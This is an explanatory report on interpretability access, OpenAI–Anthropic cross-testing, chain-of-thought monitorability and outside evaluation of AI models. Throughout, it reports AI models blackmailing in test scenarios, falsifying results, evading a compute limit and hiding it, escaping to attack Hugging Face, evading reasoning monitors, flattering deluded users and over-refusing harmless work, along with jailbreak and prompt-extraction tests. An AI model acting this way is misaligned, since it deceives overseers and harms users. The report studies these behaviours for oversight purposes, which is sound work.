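where *a* is the average size of the direction's effect on the final activations. The other two factors run from 0 to 1. The first, ρ_τ, measures how steady the effect is over the following words, and ρ_c measures how similar it is from one context to another. To use invented numbers, a direction with a large effect of 10 that varies wildly between contexts might get 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9. A weaker but more consistent direction could get 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43, so the lens would amplify it more.

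This could matter for safety, because a pattern that has a strong effect only in rare circumstances, such as a hidden trigger, might barely register. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the lens has found a "global workspace". They propose variants that pick up faster-changing information. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) suggests calculating *J* only from the pairs of positions in a text where the effect is strongest.

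*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the lens's directions in language and vision models approximately agree once one set is rotated to match the other. If that holds more widely, researchers might be able to translate one model's directions into another's and apply findings about one model to the other.

### What developers keep back

Without the weights of closed models, outsiders cannot repeat the experiments that matter most for safety. In one of these, Anthropic suppressed the patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent a suspicion of being tested. The model, which had never threatened blackmail in that test scenario, then did so some of the time. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed "manipulation" while the model was writing falsified results to a file. Outsiders can apply the same technique to Qwen, but they must rely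 on Anthropic's account of what happened in Claude.

Developers hold back training data even when they release weights. The Qwen team trained its sparse autoencoders on samples of in-house data, so outsiders can use the tools but can't reproduce them exactly or trace a worrying feature to the documents that caused it. The joint review lists methods for finding the training examples behind an output, but these need the training data. Olmo 3, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a useful exception because its developers publish the data too.

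Negative results are harder to assess, because an outsider doesn't know which ones exist. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Some teams do publish negative results. Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders performed poorly on practical tasks, and the Gemma Scope paper reports that its transcoders disrupted the model's predictions more than comparable sparse autoencoders did. Anthropic's interpretability team posts informal notes, such as *Circuits Updates* (2025), with minor findings it is unlikely to turn into papers.

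These examples come from research on methods, where a failure does a company little harm. A failed safety test on a product about to go on sale could harm the company more, so companies may not be as open about those failures.

Outsiders cannot work out what share of its safety research a company publishes, or whether that share is falling, because they can count the published papers but not the finished projects the company kept to itself. If a company tripled its research but only doubled its published papers, it would look more open even though it was publishing a smaller share of its work.

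### Are open-weight models enough?

Open-weight models are mostly adequate substitutes for closed ones when developing interpretability methods. Circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens both came from work on closed models, and both work to some extent on open ones. Sceptics can also download the same open weights and check the results, which they can't do with Anthropic's work on Claude. Outsiders can make discoveries in open models too. While replicating the lens, Nanda's team noticed that ambiguous sentences activated Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean", and these tokens seemed to affect how Qwen interpreted the sentence.

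Open-weight models are less useful for studying the newest abilities. The joint review says that the mechanisms found in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Larger open models narrow the gap, but Nanda still had to write easier tests for a 2026 Qwen model than Anthropic had used on Claude. When the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, he could not tell whether his team had made a mistake or Qwen was too weak. Running his own code on Claude would have helped him find out, but he had no access to its weights.

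If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, outsiders cannot study its mechanism until an open model has it too, and by then the closed model may have been in use for months. Outsiders also depend on companies continuing to release strong open models, which no company has to do.

Studying open-weight models would not be enough to check a particular product, even if the lag disappeared. Two equally capable models can have different faults because their developers trained them differently. Finding no hidden goal in Qwen is little evidence that Claude has none, so someone would still have to examine Claude.

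## What have rival companies done together on safety?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's closed models, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI called it the first major exercise of its kind. In 2026 the two companies worked on a contract for more tests and began safety talks with Google DeepMind. They also exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

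### How the 2025 tests worked

Each company tested the other's models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send prompts to a model and receive answers. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Anthropic left out the stronger o3-pro because its testing software did not work well with that model's API. GPT-5 was not yet available for testing.

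Each company relaxed some of its safety filters for the other. These filters are separate from the model and can block a request, such as one for a bomb recipe, before the model can refuse it. Relaxing them let the testers study the models themselves, but it also means the results do not describe ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can have extra filters and instructions.

OpenAI mostly ran test sets that it already used on its own models. In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude invented unusual situations and talked to the OpenAI model as the user. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was scoring. The scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

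### What the companies found

| What the test measured | Tester | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Answering factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more false statements |
| Scheming in 13 simulated tasks, 100 runs each | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; almost no difference between the two companies |
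| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than o3 or Sonnet 4 |
| Refusing requests without good reason | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of transcripts, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% |

The password test checks whether a model follows the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority for when its developer, a business customer and a user want different things. In one example, Opus 4 had hidden instructions to protect the password "PLANETARY", and the user asked for an acrostic poem that would spell it out. Opus 4 offered a poem about mushrooms instead.

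Claude also did slightly better than o3 in longer conversations where the user tried to talk the model out of its instructions. This comparison probably overstates Claude's advantage, because human testers had found these attacks while testing OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed the same messages to Claude. Someone who adapted the attacks to Claude's answers might have had more success.

Claude refused more in OpenAI's tests and o3 refused more in Anthropic's, but the two results are compatible because the tests measured different kinds of refusal. OpenAI asked for facts, such as a person's date of birth, and Claude usually refused because it was unsure. Anthropic counted refusals to do harmless work, such as when o3 declined to review a document for a simulated security team.

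Claude's caution about facts meant that it gave fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. On one set of short questions, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but o3 answered many more questions. As a hypothetical example, if half of each model's answers were right, a model that answered 30 out of 100 questions would get 15 right and 15 wrong, while one that answered 90 would get 45 right and 45 wrong. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. OpenAI adds that current models do very well on these questions when they can search the web.

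Anthropic's most worrying results were about misuse. When a customer's instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave simulated users detailed help with making drugs and planning attacks, usually after a simple direct request. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it resisted more, and the user often had to give an elaborate excuse. o3's good results on misuse depended partly on the tester. When Anthropic ran a second automated tester 50 times on each model, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

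Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user or praise for them. In the worst cases, a model advised a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions a few turns later. Anthropic saw this most often in GPT-4.1 and its own Opus 4. Even o3 accepted a simulated cancer patient's story that an oncologist was poisoning them, and gave advice on collecting evidence.

To their credit, both companies reported results that favoured a rival. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models, meaning that they behaved at least as closely to how their developers intended. However, its detailed findings show that o4-mini did worse on many measures, including misuse. Results that favour a rival are easier to believe than a company's praise for its own product, although each company still chose which tests to run.

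### How far to trust the results

Both companies warned against using the numbers to rank the models. OpenAI developed almost all of its scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models. It also found that the software grading resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, made many mistakes. The mistakes affected every model but were more common for Claude, which often redirected a harmful request instead of flatly refusing it. OpenAI thinks these mistakes explain most of the small gap between Claude and its own reasoning models on that test.

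Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and OpenAI's models sometimes struggled with it. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. In another test, Claude succeeded much more often than OpenAI's models at completing a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. A tester unfamiliar with a rival's model can therefore make it look less dangerous than it is.

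It is not clear that either company learned much from the exercise. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and that its own tests had already shown similar strengths in its reasoning models. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in Claude and improved its testing tools.

The companies also disagreed about the effort involved. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, while Anthropic said that this kind of coordination takes a lot of organising and would be only a small part of its safety testing. Anthropic thinks companies can reach more people by publishing their tests for anyone to use. That seems right for tests that need only a public API. In this case, a rival's cooperation added the relaxed filters and a chance to compare results before publication.

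### Could either company look inside the other's models?

Anthropic and OpenAI could not use interpretability methods on each other's models. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing all need a model's activations, and the API returned only text. Anthropic had traced circuits in its own Claude 3.5 Haiku a few months earlier, but it could study OpenAI's GPT-4.1 only through the model's answers.

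The companies had different access to each other's chains of thought. OpenAI quoted passages of Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic could not use tests that relied on OpenAI's private reasoning text. OpenAI noticed that o3 usually wrote openly about planning to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided such language even when it then misled someone. In one scenario, Opus 4 got around a limit on its computing power. When challenged, it planned an answer that would seem cooperative without admitting what it had done. OpenAI could see that this reasoning was evasive but could not check whether Claude's activations represented the deception more plainly.

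Interpretability might have made the blackmail test more informative. OpenAI found that reasoning models sometimes wrote that they suspected they were being tested, and this suspicion may make them behave better. When Anthropic later suppressed the internal patterns linked to it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. The same experiment on o3 could show whether its 9% blackmail rate is an underestimate, but Anthropic would need to change o3's activations while the model was running.

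OpenAI could have done this for Anthropic without sharing o3's weights. Anthropic would have sent its scenarios and code, and OpenAI would have looked for the matching patterns in o3, suppressed them and returned the new blackmail rate. Anthropic would have had to trust that OpenAI had found the right patterns and reported the result honestly. Neither company describes trying anything like this.

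Rival companies have cooperated more closely on interpretability through published research. Examples include the joint review of circuit tracing and Nanda's tests of the Jacobian lens, neither of which required a company to let a competitor examine a closed model.

### The 2026 agreement

On 21 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean summary of the report, adds that the companies and their lawyers had worked earlier in the year to complete it. Both companies declined to comment.

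According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data. It is unclear whether "data" includes transcripts. If it does, the testers could not reanalyze them later with better methods.

This was much the same access as in 2025, so the agreement would not have let either company study the internals of the other's models. It also would not have covered the unreleased prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack that July.

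Other news outlets disagreed about what had happened to the deal. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Mint and Rai, 2026) reported that the companies were still negotiating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that they had dropped the deal, citing a summary on the podcast The AI Daily Brief that called it "abandoned for unknown reasons".

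The original report supports the view that the talks were over. Its headline was *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, and it introduced the idea as a solution that "could lie in the recent past". The present tense in the other accounts is probably a mistake. But the claim that the companies abandoned the deal also goes beyond the evidence, because SBS and AzerNEWS both report that it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents. The talks most likely ended without a signed agreement, since there is no public record of one.

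Nobody has reported why. Ehsan offers two possible reasons from his own analysis. One is the risk of distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A rival with API access could collect those answers while claiming to test the model. But the companies had accepted that risk in 2025, and a promise not to keep data would have reduced it.

The other is legal liability. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a dangerous fault and OpenAI went on selling the model, anyone the model later harmed could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, made a similar point about companies that release a model after a rival has warned them about it. The agreement excluded unreleased models, so his example doesn't fit it exactly, but a warning about a model already on sale could also be costly. Liability is a more plausible explanation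 than distillation, though there is no direct evidence for either. The July incidents may also have changed OpenAI's priorities.

OpenAI has since turned to outside evaluators, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training, which goes well beyond what the earlier agreement would have offered Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic fear evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. They would presumably worry more about giving access to a competitor's own staff.

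### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The six members do not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about three subjects:

- vulnerabilities, such as a way of getting around a model's safeguards
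- threats, such as an attempt to break into or manipulate an AI system
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm

Suppose Google finds a prompt that makes Gemini give instructions for a weapon. It can send the prompt to Anthropic, which can try it on Claude within minutes. An interpretability finding is harder to share because Anthropic would have to repeat much of the analysis on its own model. This may be one reason companies have found it easier to agree on sharing vulnerabilities. Another may be that a single prompt reveals little about how a company builds its models.

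The agreement covers exchanges between companies, so the public cannot judge how much they share or how quickly. A member that kept an embarrassing fault to itself would be hard to catch.

The Forum has also published briefs and technical reports on topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities, company safety frameworks and outside assessment. These mostly describe good practice, and the 2025 tests give more information about how particular models behave. The Forum and philanthropic partners set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

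### Talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A spokesperson said the talks had been under way since Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

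Talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appeared to concern safety rather than a broader agreement to slow development, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the companies didn't need an exemption from competition law for the talks, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the US government consider one.

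Lehane gave no details about the cooperation, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). The Greek news site Newsbeast reported in *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that the companies had published no joint text on the scope or aims of the talks. They had also not said whether they would exchange test results, as OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2025.

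The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the main result known so far, a plan for a standards body without government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Common standards could help with interpretability if they required each company to run agreed tests on its own model's internals and publish the results, but no report on the talks mentions such a requirement.

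## Can developers agree to keep model reasoning readable?

Researchers at rival companies have publicly agreed on the aim of keeping models' chains of thought readable. A model's monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect its behaviour from that text. METR and Redwood depended on monitorability when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, quoted in the commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, said the investigation would have been much worse if the agents had reasoned in their activations instead of in text.

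Investigators, regulators and victims all rely on monitorability, but any developer can reduce it without the others' agreement. A company that moves reasoning out of the text to make its model faster has much the same incentives as one that withholds a safety method, and its rivals may copy the technique to keep up. The first company has more reason for restraint, though, because its own staff read the text to find out what their models are doing.

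### How reasoning becomes less readable

Suppose a model in training has to fix a program so that it passes some tests, and the model writes in its reasoning that changing the tests would be easier. If the automated grader checks only the finished program, the model gains nothing by leaving that sentence out. If the developer penalises the sentence, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, which removes the evidence from its reasoning.

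Developers would lose an effective way to catch cheating if they could no longer read a model's reasoning. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that GPT-4o could catch cheating on coding tasks by a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, far better when it read the model's reasoning than when it monitored only actions and outputs.

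Rewarding reasoning for being short or inoffensive carries a similar risk. Training a model's answers to please people may also change its reasoning indirectly, because the same weights usually produce both.

A company can also change the architecture so that the model needs to write less text as it reasons. A standard transformer model runs through its layers in order each time it writes a word. It can send a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down and reading it again, so it has to write out some of the steps in any long series. With recurrent depth, the model repeats some of its layers before writing the next word, so it can take more steps without writing them down. In *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, Kahn (2026) wrote on 3 September that OpenAI had used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

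Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops further. It is the longest chain of computing steps a model can take without passing through something a person could read. In a standard model, it is proportional to the number of layers, *L*. If a model runs *b* of those layers *r* times, the depth is roughly proportional to

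*L* + (*r* − 1) × *b*

Suppose a model has 100 layers and runs 50 of them three times. Its depth is then 100 + 2 × 50 = 200, twice the original. If it runs them 20 times, the depth is 1,050. A more radical design would pass activations from one word to the next without turning them into text, so the depth would keep growing for as long as the model ran. Researchers call this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

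Greenblatt said the reports about Astra might be the worst development for AI safety so far, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the reporting was confused and that the depth of the company's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is closer to the example with three loops than to the one with 20. Some critics were relieved but still worried that OpenAI or a competitor would add more loops later.

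### What the July 2025 paper asked for

The main public statement on the subject is a position paper from July 2025. Its 41 authors, including Pachocki, worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, at the UK AI Security Institute, and at research groups such as METR. Four other experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, endorsed the paper. The authors wrote as individuals, so the paper did not bind their employers. None of the authors worked for xAI or a Chinese developer.

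In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why monitoring a model by reading its reasoning might work. Models cannot do some hard tasks without writing out their steps, and they often write them out even when they don't need to. The first reason is stronger, since a model can more easily stop writing steps it doesn't need than steps it does. But a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and the researchers leave open whether the most serious harms require much reasoning.

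They ask frontier developers to do three things:

- develop standard tests of monitorability
- publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models
- take the results into account when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it

A developer might, for example, go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to read during training. Korbak and colleagues think a company could reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning in return for a much better-behaved model. They warn that a rigid promise might block useful safety methods, and they do not ask anyone to rule out a technique. Steven Adler, a critic of OpenAI, described a stricter rule than the paper's when he said that using recurrent depth seemed to break one of the industry's few red lines.

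### What tests have found since

The simplest tests use another language model to grade the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) grades legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text includes the steps needed to reach the answer) this way. Such tests are easy to run, but a false explanation could still score well if it were clear and complete.

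In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and three universities tested whether models could control what they wrote in their reasoning when asked. For example, they might ask a model to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't follow such an instruction would probably struggle to disguise its reasoning.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on tests of more than 13 models on over 14,000 tasks. The rate at which models followed instructions about their reasoning ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10%. The same models followed similar instructions in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. One OpenAI model, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had already used the word and then used it four more times.

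On this kind of test, Astra controlled the text of its reasoning much more often than GPT-5.5 Thinking or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is bad for monitoring. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the rates were 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

OpenAI also measured how much misbehaviour an automated monitor caught when given only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Even the monitor given both did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

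OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that models like Astra could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to try. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, and that it found no sign that Astra hid complex reasoning inside ordinary text. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. That may be too optimistic, because a task can require written reasoning without requiring the model to write anything incriminating.

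Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on this kind of monitoring:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company has to supervise.
- They are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing anything down.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests support the last point. Without written reasoning, Astra could handle maths problems that would take a person about 30 minutes. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* estimates 5 to 9 minutes for a model of Astra's general ability. The institute warned that the 30-minute figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

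Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 paper, who now works at OpenAI, attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to recurrent depth or direct pressure on the reasoning text. That doesn't fully explain why reinforcement learning made models much worse at controlling their reasoning in the March study, while the newer models, according to Korbak, got better at it during that stage of training. *What is neuralese?* also points out that outsiders have no direct evidence about Astra's depth or how much it affected monitorability. If Korbak is right, a ban on recurrent depth would not have prevented most of the decline.

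### What developers have committed to

The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) recommends, as industry norms, that developers publish monitorability tests and, "all else equal", avoid training reasoning to "look nice". It also recommends that they prefer architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability methods can provide similar insight. The Forum adds that other considerations may override these norms, so a member could use recurrent depth without clearly breaking them.

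OpenAI has given the most detail about its own practice. Pachocki writes that the company has tried to follow a rule of not supervising the reasoning process, so training rewards depend on the outcome. It hides the raw reasoning from users, mainly because public embarrassment could create pressure to clean it up. (It also wants to make it harder for rivals to train models on the text.)

| Developer | Public position or practice |
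| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Tries not to supervise reasoning; publishes test results; says it will not accept a decline "beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment, but does not name the limit |
| Anthropic | Has discussed monitorability in system cards; disclosed that it had accidentally put training pressure on reasoning text |
| Google DeepMind | Has discussed monitorability in system cards; its researchers proposed the measure of opaque serial depth |
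| Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Belong to the Forum, which recommends the norms above |

Most of these describe current practice, which a company could change without breaking a promise. Anthropic's accident also shows that a developer can put pressure on reasoning text unintentionally, so even a sincere promise needs checking.

### Could a rule hold?

The online debate *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* opens with a proposal that developers use a model internally only if it failed to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after serious efforts to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use any interpretability technique that the developer used in practice. A company could therefore adopt an opaque architecture if it had good enough tools for reading activations.

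One reply argues for banning certain architectures as well. By the time a company runs the sabotage tests, it has already paid to train the model. Starting again would be extremely expensive, so its staff have strong reasons to argue that a bad result doesn't count. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for. The proposer answers that companies would be easier to persuade to drop a technique once there was evidence of harm. But that evidence might take several generations of models to appear, by which time the company would already depend on the technique.

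| Rule | What someone would have to check | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not reward or penalise reasoning text | Training code and records | Misses indirect pressure |
| Limit opaque serial depth | The architecture, or a verified figure for its depth | Misses other causes of decline |
| Pass monitorability tests | Unredacted results and test methods | Invites disputes after training |

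A rival with ordinary API access could check very little of this. It cannot see OpenAI's raw reasoning text or find out what the graders saw. It also cannot measure how well Astra works without written reasoning, because OpenAI does not offer that setting to the public.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report verified figures for opaque serial depth, perhaps as a multiple of the depth of a known open-weight model. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. A regulator or independent assessor might not need to see the designs to verify the figures, because they could interview employees and give them a way to flag false ones. They would also review the company's tests and run their own, for example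 every six months.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research will assess whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under the same terms, Redwood might uncover a false figure in its interviews and be unable to make it public.

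A developer that agreed to keep its models' reasoning readable would give up some performance or efficiency, and perhaps a useful way of training models to reason more safely. It would also have to disclose something about its designs. Redwood accepts this drawback, but Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argues that publishing technical methods helps others build more capable models, so it should require an extraordinary public benefit. Several researchers, including Korbak, want a commitment from all the major developers, because a company that gave up looping while its competitors continued would fall behind. Pachocki goes further and calls for mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

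### Is the text worth protecting?

Achiam also thinks a readable chain of thought is too fragile to rely on for long-term safety. There is good evidence that the chain of thought can omit what influenced an answer. In 2025, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications.

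These results are weaker evidence about long, difficult tasks, where a model may have to write down its working. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava also found in 2026 that a hint can shape a model's written steps even when the model doesn't mention the hint. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

Exame reports that the UK AI Security Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions, but 51% when also given the full reasoning. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have misled the monitor, or the two related models may share blind spots. Nobody has published the reason or the number of cases. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process the raw reasoning. The institute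 says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind nevertheless calls the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation argues that although developers will probably lose this tool eventually, they should not break it now, while nothing can replace it. The evidence supports them, provided that monitors also check what models do. An imperfect record of a model's reasoning can still reveal misconduct, as it did after the Hugging Face attack, but reasoning that looks harmless is weak evidence that a model is safe.

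OpenAI has begun to monitor more than its models' text. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that first runs probes on a model's activations, then has other models examine its reasoning and actions. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about that incident, so this is weaker evidence that the system works than catching a new one would be.

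## How far can outsiders see inside a company's models?

Most outsiders who test a closed model see only its text output. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few independent evaluators use internal systems, and one of those evaluators studies activations. The companies chose the evaluators and set most of the terms.

| Route to access | Who decides | What outsiders can examine | What they can publish |
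| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary agreement with the UK or US institute | The developer and the institute | Usually an early version through an API, sometimes with filters off or with the chain of thought | The institutes publish some results, but the terms are mostly confidential |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The model, through an API or other technical means, and its source code | Officials must protect trade secrets |
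| Contract with an independent evaluator | The developer | Anything from an API to internal systems | Whatever the contract allows, usually after the developer removes confidential information |

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so an evaluator still needs a contract, and the company decides what access to offer.

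### What governments can see

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024, the institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. It completed 90% of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks but only 36% of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The institutes also found that jailbreaks could get answers the model should have withheld.

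CAISI later had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. Without needing interpretability, it found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025).

Both institutes were among the outside testers of GPT-5 in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the deepest access OpenAI gave any tester was to a version without safety filters or training to refuse harmful requests. The longest continuous access was between two and three weeks. The UK institute later received the raw reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra.

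The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to check compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can request access to the model and fine a developer that refuses. The article does not mention activations, though its phrase "technical means" could include them.

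The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and, for most evaluations, at least 20 business days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define what "appropriate" means in practice. The code refers only to best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" processes. It is more specific about a company's own evaluators, listing activations and gradients among the things they may need.

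Governments may lack the staff to use their legal powers. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments would struggle to recruit enough experts and keep up with new models. They propose that private organisations do most audits, while governments set the minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors. They don't want a purely private system, in which audits might become a formality.

### What evaluators usually got

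Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Grey-box and white-box access was "highly limited". Government institutes sometimes got deeper access, such as to chains of thought and internal documents. Evaluations were also one-off, so a company could update a model without letting evaluators examine it again.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which it considers the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models was one of the first audits to reach this level. The highest level would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company, which nobody can do yet.

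Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model itself, and match each level to a term in the EU code:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable | Term in the EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Black-box access and basic information, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model | Best practice |
| 2 | Grey-box access, such as log-probabilities and some activations, and details of the company's own tests | A large increase in ability | State of the art |
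| 3 | White-box access and full internal test reports | A dramatic increase in ability, or a release that depends on the result | More innovative |

The matching is their own interpretation, and the Commission could read the code differently. If the Commission agreed with them, a company claiming state-of-the-art evaluation would have to provide more than prompts and answers.

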